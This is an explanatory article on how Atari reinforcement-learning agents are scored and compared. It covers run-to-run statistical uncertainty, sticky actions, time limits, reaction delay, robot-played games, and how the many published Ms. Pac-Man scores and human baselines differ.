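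To find out, the researchers used Atari 100k, a test that needs less computation, with 26 games and about two hours of practice on each. They trained each of five published methods 100 times per game. They then repeatedly drew small random sets of these runs and calculated the median that a paper with only those runs would have reported.

The medians varied widely. With five runs each, the median for a method called SPR could plausibly be anywhere from 9 percentage points below to 18 points above the median for one called DrQ. Agarwal and colleagues put the number of runs needed closer to 50 to 100 than to the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Even with 100 runs in each set, the medians of two sets of SPR runs could differ by 20%.

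Using few runs also biased the median, upward for some methods and downward for others. For SPR, going from five runs to 100 shifted the median by about a third of SPR's average lead over DrQ.

Several published rankings looked doubtful after this analysis. Agarwal and colleagues also re-examined results from the full-length Atari test, where agents train for 200 million frames:

| Published claim | Test | What Agarwal and colleagues found |
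|---|---|---|
| OTR beats DER (both are versions of Rainbow for short training) | Atari 100k | DER may be the better one |
| CURL beats DER | Atari 100k | DER is probably better; CURL's score was the best of ten evaluations during training |
| SUNRISE beats DER | Atari 100k | Much of the lead came from picking the best of eight settings for each game |
| M-IQN beats Rainbow | 200 million frames | The ranges of plausible scores overlap heavily |
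| C51 is far better than DQN | 200 million frames | The ranges overlap once DQN uses a newer training procedure |

Unlike in the other cases, more runs would not have fixed the problem with CURL and SUNRISE. The best of ten noisy results, like a human record, is higher than a typical result, however often researchers repeat the procedure. Agent57's published scores have a milder version of this problem, because its developers averaged six runs but then took the highest point the average reached during training.

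The overlaps in the last two rows mean that the published evidence was too limited to rank the agents, not that the agents are equally good. Agarwal and colleagues point out that SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, yet more runs showed that it was real.

A similar doubt applies to Rainbow-IQN's lead over Rainbow. Toromanoff and colleagues report medians of 3.13% and 2.83% on the record scale, each from one run on the full set of games. When they repeated the training five times on 14 of the games, the median for those games typically varied by about 0.2 points between runs. They took this as a sign of stability, but a lead of 0.3 is not much larger. (The median over the full set may vary less, since it covers more games.)

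Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a range, calculated by a method called the bootstrap. For each game, a computer draws at random from the existing runs, allowing repeats, until it has the original number of runs. It then averages the scores over all games and repeats the process thousands of times. The range covers the middle 95% of these averages.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also recommends the interquartile mean, mainly because it gives much narrower uncertainty ranges than the median for the same number of runs. With it, five to ten runs are usually enough for an average over 26 games, but not for a single game, because the bootstrap has only that game's few runs to draw from. Even with 30 runs, the ranges for many individual games were too narrow. A small lead in one game therefore needs much more evidence than a small lead in the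 average.

These ranges also treat the set of games as fixed. When Agarwal and colleagues drew the games at random as well, to see how an agent might do on a different collection, the ranges became much wider. They could calculate only this kind of range for MuZero, because they had just one run per game.

### What papers report now

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) write in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the interquartile mean with a bootstrap range has become one of the most popular ways to report results. They object that readers mistake the range for a measure of how much an agent's performance varies. The range describes uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as researchers add runs, even if half the runs keep failing.

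Tanaka and Mahmood propose also reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores, or the lowest and highest observed if those are not known. They compared DQN and Rainbow on five Atari games and found that the two agents' scores varied between runs by similar amounts, which were large in some games. Although Rainbow had higher average scores, the outcome of a single training run was no more predictable.

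Older methods remain in use alongside the new measures. In July 2026, Lu and colleagues compared pairs of agents on 26 games by dividing the difference in their scores by the human score minus the random-play score, and counted the games in which each agent did better. They trained each agent they reproduced only once. In Pong, their version of an agent called STORM averaged 18.7, plus or minus 1.6. That margin covers 20 games played by one trained agent, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. The original STORM paper reported 11.0, although the testing may have differed.

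## What must match before two scores can be compared

Two agents can get different scores at the same game because researchers tested them with different settings. Researchers can choose whether the emulator adds randomness, whether it stops a game after five minutes or lets it run for days, and whether it pauses the game while the agent calculates its next move. Some of these choices change a score by a few per cent, while others determine whether the agent has to react to the game at all.

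### Memorised moves

Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute to show how far an agent can get by replaying memorised moves in a game without randomness. The Brute records the sequences of moves it has tried and the points each one earned. One try is enough, because the same sequence always earns the same points. The Brute doesn't need to interpret the picture on the screen. It replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally inserts a random move. If the change earns more points, the Brute keeps it.

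After 50 million frames of practice, the Brute averaged about twice DQN's score in Asterix and Space Invaders, though it did much worse in Beam Rider and Freeway. In an earlier test with a different procedure, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Sticky actions are meant to defeat this kind of play without making the games harder for agents that react to the screen. In the usual setting, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous input on every frame. The chance that a new input takes effect exactly k frames late is therefore

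0.75 × 0.25ᵏ

The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. An agent that chooses an action every four frames loses the whole action only once in 256 times. Delays are a bigger problem for a memorised sequence, because the chance that 20 changes of input in a row all happen on the right frame is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Once a move comes late, the rest of the sequence may no longer fit what is happening in the game.

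Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions. The last column gives Toromanoff and colleagues' scores for random play.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 269 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 414 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
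| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 88 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 136 |

With sticky actions, the Brute does about as well as random play in all five games, while DQN's scores barely change. A third agent, which learned from hand-designed features of the screen, lost 18% of its score in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, so sticky actions can lower the score even of an agent that reacts to the screen. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in MinAtar, a set of miniature games modelled on Atari games, where sticky actions lowered every agent's score but left the comparison between agents much the same.

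Researchers had tried milder remedies before. DQN's developers made the agent wait for a random number of moves, up to 30, at the start of each game, and others started the agent at a random point in a game a person had played. Machado and colleagues object that the game is still deterministic after the start, so programs like the Brute still do well, and that waiting makes no difference in Freeway. Starting partway through also changes which scores are possible, since an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer win 21 to 0.

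Memorising is a legitimate way to get a high score in a game that never varies, and human players did it in the original Pac-Man. But such a score doesn't show that the player could cope if anything changed, so a score from a deterministic test should not be compared directly with one from a test with sticky actions. The programmer John Carmack points out in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that results from Atari 100k, the two-hour test, come from a deterministic test.

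### Lives, buttons and the score signal

DQN's developers ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, to help it learn the value of a life, but they tested it on whole games. Machado and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which ending episodes this way lowered an agent's performance. They recommend ending episodes only at game over, partly because the signal for a lost life is knowledge about the particular game.

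The software libraries that researchers use to run these tests still differ on whether losing a life ends an episode. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) reports that CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. In his experiments with DQN, this setting made a large difference to the results. Two researchers who accept their libraries' defaults can therefore train the same method under different rules without noticing.

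Libraries also usually offer the agent only the joystick positions and button presses that have an effect in the game, instead of all 18 actions. This should make learning easier, because the agent has fewer useless moves to try, but it is less clear how much easier. Castro found that the choice could change DQN's results substantially, whereas Carmack reports a "surprisingly small impact" from using 18 actions instead of four, because the agent soon settles on a few of them. The effect probably depends on the game and the length of training. Toromanoff and colleagues also note that the list of useful actions for some games differs between versions of the software. One researcher failed to reproduce DQN's score in Breakout for this reason.

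In Breakout and Pong, the human and the agent may also have used different controls. People originally played both games with a paddle, a knob that moves the bat smoothly, but ALE reduces it to left, right or no movement.

Some agents read the console's memory, which no human player can do, although in Bellemare and colleagues' early tests it made little difference whether an agent used the memory or the screen. Even agents that see only the screen have an advantage in training, because they receive from ALE the exact number of points they have just earned. In Yars' Revenge, the score is not displayed most of the time, so a person learning to play lacks this information.

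### The best run or a typical one

DeepMind tested DQN regularly during training and reported the score of the best version it found. This raises the reported score and leaves out any later decline. In Centipede, the agent with hand-designed features learned to play well early in training and then lost most of its skill. Reporting its best version would give it a high score, even though training it for the full period produces a poor player.

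Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score from the last games an agent plays while still learning (they used 100). This can make an agent look worse than it is, because most agents make some random moves during training to discover better ones. Carmack notes that agents score much worse when 10% of their moves are random than when 1% are. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong move at the edge loses a life.

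### Time limits and emulator faults

A time limit matters most for agents that rarely die. In Atlantis, a good agent can survive indefinitely, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a limit also makes good agents hard to tell apart. Several leading agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all were still playing when time ran out.

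Mistakes about the time limit can produce impossible results. As of 2019, the highest published score for Atlantis was 2,311,815, from the paper that introduced the PPO method. Toromanoff and colleagues consider it almost certainly wrong, since no agent could earn that many points within the 30-minute limit that was standard then. The developers of another agent, C51, made the same mistake and later corrected their paper.

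Bellemare and colleagues introduced a limit on game length because some games might never end. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed it, Battle Zone consistently froze and Yars' Revenge sometimes did. After a freeze, even 20 hours of random moves neither earned a point nor ended the game. A single frozen game can ruin a whole training run, so Toromanoff and colleagues stopped any game in which the agent had gone five minutes without a reward.

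Toromanoff and colleagues also found a problem with very high scores. In Asterix, the counter returns to zero at one million, and ALE treats this as a loss of a million points. One of their agents played Asterix almost perfectly, but its reported scores climbed to a million and then jumped randomly between zero and a million. A weaker agent that stopped at 900,000 would have appeared better. Video Pinball and Defender have the same fault. Since none of the 61 games they tested has a real penalty of more than 1,000 points, they suggest ignoring any larger loss.

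In some games, including Breakout, nothing happens until the player presses the fire button. An agent that hasn't learned this can spend a long time on a motionless screen. Toromanoff and colleagues don't regard the requirement as a fault, because they think a general agent ought to learn how to start a game.

### SABER

In 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues combined these decisions into one set of rules called SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning). Most of the rules came from Machado and colleagues' recommendations. The main additions were unlimited playing time and the comparison with human records.

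| Condition | Common practice before | SABER's rule | Likely effect on an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | A random wait at the start | Sticky actions, 25% | Lower, especially for memorised play |
| Lost lives | End the training episode | Only game over ends it | Higher or lower |
| Actions | Only those the game uses | All 18 | Lower or unchanged |
| Time limit | 5 or 30 minutes | 100 hours, or 5 minutes without a reward | Higher if the agent rarely dies |
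| Reported score | Best version found in training | Average of 100 consecutive training games | Lower |

The rules apply in training as well as testing, so they exclude systems such as Go-Explore that trained without randomness. Researchers report scores after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames so that others can also compare agents trained on fewer frames.

Toromanoff and colleagues first retested Rainbow, one of the best agents at the time, under the stricter conditions but with the usual 30-minute limit. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% on a scale where the human record is 100%. Under the stricter conditions, the median fell to 2.61%, the mean fell from 24.1% to 17.1%, and Rainbow beat the record in one game instead of two. The median fell by about 1.6 points, almost as much as Rainbow's lead of about 1.8 points over DQN when both agents followed the same rules.

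Changing the rules can therefore raise or lower scores by as much as years of progress would. The experiment doesn't show which rule mattered most, because the researchers changed several at once. They also used their own version of Rainbow and trained it only once on the full set of games, so some of the drop may have other causes.

Next, they varied the time limit for Rainbow and for their own agent, Rainbow-IQN:

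| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean | Games above the record (Rainbow / Rainbow-IQN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.9% | 2.61% | 17.6% | 0 / 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.1% | 2.81% | 20.2% | 1 / 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.5% | 3.13% | 30.9% | 3 / 4 |

Removing the limit raised the means a lot but the medians very little. Most of the gain came from a few games that the agents could play for hours. In Asteroids, for example, Rainbow-IQN learned to survive indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow did so in none.

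A five-minute limit is unfair to agents when the records took hours to set, but it explains very little of the gap in a typical game. Even with unlimited time, Rainbow-IQN's median score across games was only 3.13%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the record is 100%.

### When the game waits

Even under SABER's rules, agents keep one advantage over humans. In ALE, the game stands still until the agent has chosen its next action, whereas DeepMind's human tester could not pause the game. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, call this assumption unrealistic, because outside such tests the world keeps changing while an agent calculates.

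*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) gave people the same advantage by pausing the game on every frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down ran the game at 20 frames per second, a third of its normal speed. Four amateur players who knew the games played 20 of them this way, in a modified version of ALE. The researchers wanted recordings of good play for agents to learn from, and at full speed the picture changes during the 250 to 300 milliseconds people take to respond.

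A session lasted 15 minutes at 20 frames per second or less, which gives at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play at normal speed. The averages can therefore be compared with the tester's scores from 2015, which also came from games of up to five minutes. In one longer session per game, a player could continue for up to two hours, or about 40 minutes of normal play.

| Game | Tester, 2015 (average) | Game waits (average) | Game waits (best) | Game waits, long session |
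|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 440 | 554 | 864 |
| Enduro | 310 | 336 | 392 | 4,886 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,367 | 38,715 | 46,000 | 270,400 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 28,031 | 36,061 | 93,721 |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 52,774 | 64,710 | 585,570 |

The players beat the tester's average in all 18 games for which both scores exist. Some of the difference must come from the players' experience, since the tester had only two hours of practice per game. Even so, the difference shows how much a comparison can depend on giving both sides the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues list a Breakout score of 612.5 for one of the best agents of the time. That is over 2,000% on the usual scale, but about 140% if the players' average of 440 replaces the tester's score. The agent may also have had longer to play.

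Zhang and colleagues add that their players matched or beat the world record in eight games. This claim is weakened by their use of much lower records than those Toromanoff and colleagues list. Their Seaquest record is 294,940, compared with 999,999 in the other list. The two groups may have looked up records for different settings of the game.

### Slowing the agent down

The opposite experiment gives the agent a human reaction time. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) queued the agent's actions so that each one took effect a fixed number of steps after the agent chose it. They trained agents on six Atari games for 200 million frames with delays of zero to five steps, or up to 333 milliseconds. An average person takes about 250 milliseconds to respond to something they see. Longer delays significantly lowered scores in five of the games, while the results in Ms. Pac-Man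 were mixed.

Carmack saw something similar with older learning methods. As he increased the delay, scores fell quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. This is probably because a Breakout player has to put the bat in the right place at the right moment, while a Ms. Pac-Man player can often choose the next turn in advance.

Delay is a problem because the agent has to choose an action for a situation it hasn't seen yet. That situation depends on the actions already in the queue, and with 18 possible actions and a delay of five steps, there are 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, possible queues. People deal with delay by predicting. A tennis player takes about a quarter of a second to react, so they aim for where the ball will be.

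Firoiu and colleagues gave their agents a similar ability in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game for a later console. A second network predicted what state the game would be in when the agent's action took effect. With a delay of about 200 milliseconds, an agent without prediction lost all six games against a highly ranked professional, while an agent with prediction won three of eight after less than half as much training. So agents can learn to make up for part of what they lose through delay, although this experiment used a list of facts about the game instead of the picture on the screen.

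Riemer and colleagues separate the cost of playing in real time into three parts:

total loss = loss from learning + loss from inaction + loss from delay

In any test, an agent makes mistakes while it learns. When the game doesn't wait for the agent, inaction and delay can also hurt its play. Inaction means that the game continues without a new decision because the agent is still calculating the last one. More computers can solve this by running several copies of the agent that start their calculations at staggered times. They can't remove the delay, because each action is still based on an old picture of the game. In a deterministic game, the agent could in principle predict what happens in the meantime and lose nothing, but in a game with randomness it can't. An agent tested with neither randomness nor delay therefore avoids two difficulties that make each other worse.

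Many newer agents are badly prepared for real-time play with delayed actions. According to Carmack, some methods that learn from very little practice are far too slow to play in real time. Others fail when he adds a delay because, in their model of the game, every action takes effect at once.

### A robot at the joystick

Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, built a machine that has to deal with all of this. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) introduces the talk at the Upper Bound conference where he presented it. A camera filmed the screen of an Atari 2600+ (a modern remake of the console), a laptop ran the learning agent, and motors moved a joystick. The agent needed the score for its rewards, and to Carmack's surprise, the hardest part was reading it reliably from the camera picture. The team dropped some games because the score wasn't always visible.

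The version with published results no longer uses a console. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) describe a small computer that runs ALE and shows the game on a five-inch screen. Printed-style markers next to the picture show when the agent has earned a reward. A robot with three motors operates a real joystick. Excluding the time the network needs to choose an action, the joystick moves about 165 milliseconds after the screen changes, which is similar to a human reaction time.

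The agent practised six games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo) for five and a half hours each. The researchers repeated this at least four times per game, and the agent improved every time without anyone having to step in. However, these results can't be compared with human scores, because Javed and colleagues report the average reward per step instead of the score per game. The markers also show only plus one, zero or minus one, so a pill in Ms. Pac-Man counts as much as a ghost.

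A second experiment showed that the agents' skill was tied to the robot they trained on. When the researchers moved trained agents to another robot of identical design, the agents did worse in all six games. In Pong, the agent still moved the bat in the right direction but narrowly missed the ball, apparently because the second robot's timing was slightly different. The researchers let agents keep learning on the second robot in two of the games, and the agents improved again. A test in an emulator would not have revealed this weakness, because the controls there respond identically every time.

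### When fast reflexes count

Not everyone accepts that researchers should slow agents down, since reacting quickly and precisely is a real and useful ability. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, compare weightlifting with chess. Weightlifting is fair even though the strongest person wins, but it would be unfair to give a chess player extra pieces for being strong. Whether an advantage is fair depends on what the game is supposed to test. They also point out that many practical tasks require fast action, and that agents built for them should use all the speed they have.

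This is a good argument for a game like Breakout, in which good and bad players differ mostly in speed and accuracy. It is also good when the claim is only about performance, for example that a program can control a fast machine better than a person. It fails when someone uses the score as evidence of planning or understanding. An agent that dodges every ghost at the last moment may outscore a person who thinks further ahead, and we can't tell from the scores alone which of them was planning.

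A comparison must also check that an agent's apparent speed doesn't come from pausing the game. Carmack estimates that ordinary home computers can run the older learning methods at about 15 decisions per second, so those agents are fast. Bellemare and colleagues' search programs needed 15 seconds for each move, in which time a game running at normal speed would have moved on by 180 decisions. Their high scores depended on the game pausing while they computed, and did not reflect fast reactions.

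Sticky actions don't slow an agent's reactions to human speed, although Canaan and colleagues suggest that they also prevent inhuman reaction speeds. They add an average delay of only 6 milliseconds, compared with a human reaction time of 250 milliseconds. A fixed delay is a better test, but it may not be enough either. OpenAI's agents for the strategy game Dota 2 had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, and one AI researcher still thought that some of their perfectly timed interruptions were beyond any human player.

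Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest is impossible, because people and machines also differ in experience, computing power, fatigue and general knowledge. An opponent equal in every respect would have to be practically human. Most claims don't require a contest that fair. A researcher who wants to know how much of an agent's lead comes from speed can test the agent with and without a delay that matches human reaction time, and report both scores.

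## Ms. Pac-Man: one game and many scores

Random play earns about 300 points per game in the Atari port of Ms. Pac-Man. In 2017, a program from Microsoft reached 999,990. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method behind it, HRA for short. Other agents scored between those two numbers, under very different conditions:

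| Agent | What it played and received | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2011 Screen-Capture Competition | Windows release, picture on the screen | Real time, best of several games | 36,280 |
| BASS, the best learning agent of 2012 | Port, screen | 5 minutes | 1,692 |
| Tree search, 2012 | Port, with saved states for trying out moves | 5 minutes, about 15 seconds of computing per move | 22,336 |
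| DQN, 2015 | Port, screen | 5 minutes | 2,311 |
| HRA, 2017 | Port, positions of the objects | No sticky actions | 25,304 |
| HRA with stored moves, 2017 | Port, positions of the objects | Same start every time, best game | 999,990 |
| Rainbow-IQN, 2019 | Port, screen | Sticky actions, no time limit | 6,091 |
| MuZero, 2019 | Port, screen | 30 minutes, no sticky actions | 243,401 |
| Agent57, 2020 | Port, screen | 30 minutes, no sticky actions | 63,994 |
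| MEME, 2022 | Port, screen | Sticky actions | 27,055 |

All of these are averages except the competition score and the 999,990. MEME is DeepMind's faster-learning successor to Agent57, from *Human-level Atari 200x faster*.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Some of the spread comes from how the game awards points. A maze's 150 or so pills are worth about 1,500 points in total, but a player who catches all four ghosts after each of the four power pills earns 12,000. Bonus fruit appears twice per level, rising in value from 100 points for a cherry on level one to 5,000 for a banana on level seven. Two bananas are worth more than Rainbow-IQN's average score for a whole game. An agent that survives a few levels longer can therefore score many times as much.

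Rainbow-IQN was trained without most of this information because Toromanoff and colleagues limited every reward to between −1 and 1, as DQN's developers had done. A ghost worth 1,600 points therefore counted no more than a pill. They note that agents trained this way prefer many small rewards to a single large one. MuZero was trained with the real point values.

Scores also depend on how much an agent trains. When Toromanoff and colleagues let ten copies of Rainbow-IQN collect experience at once, which gave it about six times as many frames, its score rose from 6,091 to 9,901. DeepMind researchers reran Agent57 for *Human-level Atari 200x faster* and got 3,348 points after a billion frames and 57,403 after 90 billion. The second score is about 10% below the one originally published for Agent57.

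The tree search beat the 2015 tester's 15,693 points under the same five-minute limit, but it could try moves in the emulator before making them. Bellemare and colleagues also tested a simpler search that could do this too, and it scored only 1,709, hardly more than the best learning agent. The simpler search followed every possible move to the same depth, so it could look only about a third of a second ahead. The higher-scoring search spent its time on promising moves and looked much further ahead.

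MuZero also searches before it moves, but it searches in a learned model of the game, not in the game itself. It tries 50 continuations per move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports that on Ms. Pac-Man, the same trained network scored higher with this search than without it. Longer searches helped much less than they did in Go.

### Starting somewhere else

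Van Seijen and colleagues noticed that the usual random wait before the agent takes control has no effect in Ms. Pac-Man, because the game begins with a pause longer than the longest wait. Every game therefore starts from the same position. DQN, MuZero and Agent57 got the scores above with this kind of start.

A stronger test starts the agent at a random point in a game that a person has played. Several agents have scores for both:

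| Player | Usual start | Start within a person's game | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2,311 | 764 | −67% |
| Wang and colleagues' agent, 2015 | 6,284 | 2,251 | −64% |
| Ape-X, a 2018 agent | 11,255 | 6,135 | −45% |
| HRA, without stored moves | 25,304 | 23,770 | −6% |
| MuZero | 243,401 | 230,650 | −5% |
| Human tester | 15,693 | 15,375 | −2% |

A small drop is natural, because some of the pills may already be gone. DQN lost two thirds of its score, which suggests that it had learned to play well mainly in the situations that follow the usual start. MuZero and the basic version of HRA had learned something that also worked from other positions. In a similar test with sticky actions, MEME's average fell by only 9%, from 29,748.

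### How the Hybrid Reward Architecture works

Most agents learn a single estimate of how many points each move will lead to. In Ms. Pac-Man, that estimate depends on the position of every ghost and on which pills are left. Van Seijen and colleagues put the number of possible situations at around 10⁷⁷, and they split the problem into many small ones, each with only about a thousand.

First, a program written for this game finds the objects on the screen. It cuts off the top and bottom of the picture and makes eleven simple maps: one for Ms. Pac-Man, four for the ghosts, four for the same ghosts when they are blue, one for the fruit and one for all the pills. The agent also receives the direction Ms. Pac-Man is facing.

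Next, the agent learns its way around by creating a small learner for each new position Ms. Pac-Man reaches in a maze. For each possible move, the learner estimates how soon she would reach that position if she made the move and then turned at random. The estimate is close to 1 if she would arrive almost immediately and close to 0 if the position is far away. Each of the game's four mazes has about 400 positions, and the agent ended up with nearly 1,800 learners in total.

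Every pill, fruit and ghost then gets its own value. The agent looks up the estimate for the object's current position and multiplies it by a weight: 10 for a pill, 50 for a power pill, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous ghost. Finally, it adds up the values of all the objects for each move and picks the move with the highest total:

value of a move = sum over all objects of (weight × estimate for the object's position)

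Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can go left or right, and only three objects are near enough to matter (the estimates are invented):

| Object | Weight | Estimate, left | Estimate, right | Value, left | Value, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9 | 4 |
| Power pill | 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| Ghost | −1,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | −10 | −2 |
| Total | | | | 9 | 7 |

The agent goes left, towards both pills, although the ghost is on that side.

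The estimates are based on random turns, even though the agent doesn't play randomly, so that the values make sense when added together. If each learner's estimates were based on Ms. Pac-Man heading straight for its own object, the total would describe a player going in many directions at once. Because all the estimates are based on the same behaviour, their sum is exactly the value of that behaviour for the whole game. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing moves this way is not optimal, but they found that it works surprisingly well in games about finding a route.

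The method is also limited because it uses only the ghosts' current positions and does not predict where they will go next.

### What the researchers had to add

This basic version played badly, and van Seijen and colleagues fixed it in stages. The agent kept repeating the same bad route, so they added random values to its choices during the first 50 steps of each game. Its score then rose to about 10,000 points before falling. The researchers looked at its games and found that it avoided the ghosts so strongly that it couldn't finish a level.

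In the example above, once the power pill is gone, going left is worth 9 − 10 = −1 and going right is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so the agent turns away from the last pill. This happens because a whole maze of pills outweighs the danger from the ghosts, but a few pills don't. The researchers solved this by rescaling the combined value of everything worth eating to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghosts' weight to −10. With those changes, the agent in the example would go left again. They also added a bonus for moves the agent had rarely tried, which made learning faster.

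HRA therefore started with much more information than DQN or MuZero. The researchers gave it the identities and locations of the objects, which ones to eat or avoid, and how strongly to react to each. They also built in the idea that the game is about reaching places. HRA had to learn the maze layouts and pill positions by itself. DQN and MuZero had to learn all of this from the picture and the score.

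To test whether the list of objects explains HRA's high score, Van Seijen and colleagues gave almost the same information to A3C, a standard learning method from 2016. A3C scored 2,423 points with the object maps and 2,168 with the ordinary picture, so recognising the objects was not the main difficulty. But A3C received neither the weights nor the learners for each position, so the test doesn't show how much of HRA's advantage came from splitting up the problem and how much came from the other knowledge about Ms. Pac-Man that the researchers built in.

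### Where the 999,990 came from

HRA reached the maximum score only with stored moves. Without them, it averaged 25,304 points. For their last experiment, van Seijen and colleagues added a memory that recorded the agent's moves whenever it finished a level without losing a life. When the agent reached the same level again, the memory gave the recorded moves a value high enough to override everything else.

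Because the port has no randomness, the agent needs to get through each level only once. It reached 999,990 points in fewer than 3,000 games, and the counter returns to zero at a million.

Van Seijen and colleagues openly presented the experiment as a way to exploit the weakness of the fixed start, and wrote that the memory "does not generalise". They compared it to how expert players look for favourable situations and memorise them. The comparison is reasonable, but a person still has to carry out the moves by hand, and small errors in timing would soon change the game.

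HRA scored 999,990 by retrying each level until it went well and keeping the successful attempt. It still had to find a way through every level, including the later, harder ones, so the result is more than a recording. But the average of 25,304 is a much better guide to how HRA plays when it has to react.

### Which record did it break?

Press reports compared the result with two different human records. Gizmodo's *Microsoft's AI Just Shattered the Ms. Pac-Man High Score* used the arcade record of 933,580, which gave the program a 7% lead, and mentioned only afterwards that the program had played the Atari version. Gizmodo Australia published nearly the same article with a record of 266,360 for the Atari port (266,330 according to Van Seijen and colleagues), which gave the program a 275% lead.

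The port's record is the relevant one, because the arcade machine runs a different game. The arcade ghosts move partly at random, so HRA's stored moves would have been useless against them.

GameSpot's *Ms. Pac-Man world record broken* reports that Abdner Ashman of New York took the arcade record from Chris Ayra with 921,360 points against 920,310, a difference of 1,050 after more than 130 levels. Ashman raised the record to 933,580 on 6 April 2006, and Guinness World Records' *Highest score on Ms. PAC-Man* lists that score. Guinness's *Highest score on Ms. PAC-Man (turbo speed)* lists a higher score of 947,380, which Sam Miller set in 2013 on a machine modified with a chip that speeds up the game.

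The port has no single agreed record, because organisations use different rules. Van Seijen and colleagues took their record of 266,330 from highscore.com, which lists scores from emulators separately. Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard* normally accepts only games on original consoles, so no agent playing in ALE would qualify. European consoles run the game at a different speed, and Twin Galaxies ranks their scores separately. Alex Reviews Tech, a blog by a former record holder, gives the European record as 95,570.

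Toromanoff and colleagues found a Twin Galaxies record of 290,090 for American consoles in July 2019. An older Twin Galaxies ranking, which RCorcoran (2002) posted on a forum for Atari players, lists that score third, under Chris Parsley's name. Ron Corcoran is first with 2,654,680 and Todd Rogers second with 2,596,930. Scores this high require someone to keep count each time the counter passes a million. Twin Galaxies removed Rogers's scores in 2018, but Toromanoff and colleagues do not explain why Corcoran's score was no longer the record.

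The old ranking also shows roughly how well enthusiasts play. It has 18 players, and even the lowest score, 43,530, is almost three times the 2015 tester's average. If the agents' averages were added, MuZero would come fourth, Agent57 sixteenth and Rainbow-IQN last. This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the ranking uses each player's best game.

### The same agents against different humans

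The next table scores three agents on the usual scale, where random play (307.3 points) is 0%. Each row uses a different human score as 100%. The amateurs are the four experienced players from Zhang and colleagues' study, in which the game paused on every frame.

| Human score used as 100% | Points | Rainbow-IQN | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, later table | 6,951.6 | 87% | 959% | 3,659% |
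| Tester, 2015 table | 15,693.4 | 38% | 414% | 1,580% |
| Amateurs, average | 28,031 | 21% | 230% | 877% |
| Record, highscore.com | 266,330 | 2% | 24% | 91% |
| Record, Twin Galaxies, 2019 | 290,090 | 2% | 22% | 84% |

Whether Rainbow-IQN counts as "human-level" depends on which of the two tester scores is used. It passes DeepMind's 75% line with the later score but gets only halfway to it with the 2015 score, so the claim that it plays about as well as a lightly trained person is weak. The comparison with the record is clearer evidence, because Rainbow-IQN reaches only 2% of it and would still be far below the best players after a large allowance for luck and playing time.

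The percentages can also mislead within a single paper. In the MuZero paper, the agent scores 3,659% in games with the usual start and 1,518% in games that begin partway through a person's play. MuZero's raw score is only 5% lower in the second test. Most of the difference comes from the human score, which is 6,951.6 in the first test and 15,375 in the second.

Agent57 is clearly better than the tester, whichever score one uses, but it is less clear whether it is better than an experienced amateur. It averaged more than twice as many points as Zhang and colleagues' players, but its games could last 30 minutes, while theirs stopped after the equivalent of five minutes or less. In the one longer session, which allowed about 40 minutes of normal play, a player scored 93,721, above Agent57's average of 63,994.

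MuZero's average is 2.6 times the score from that long session, even though its games had a shorter time limit. Neither player had to react quickly, because the game waited for both. The difference in scores is good evidence that MuZero plays the port much better than an experienced amateur, although the comparison uses only one human game.

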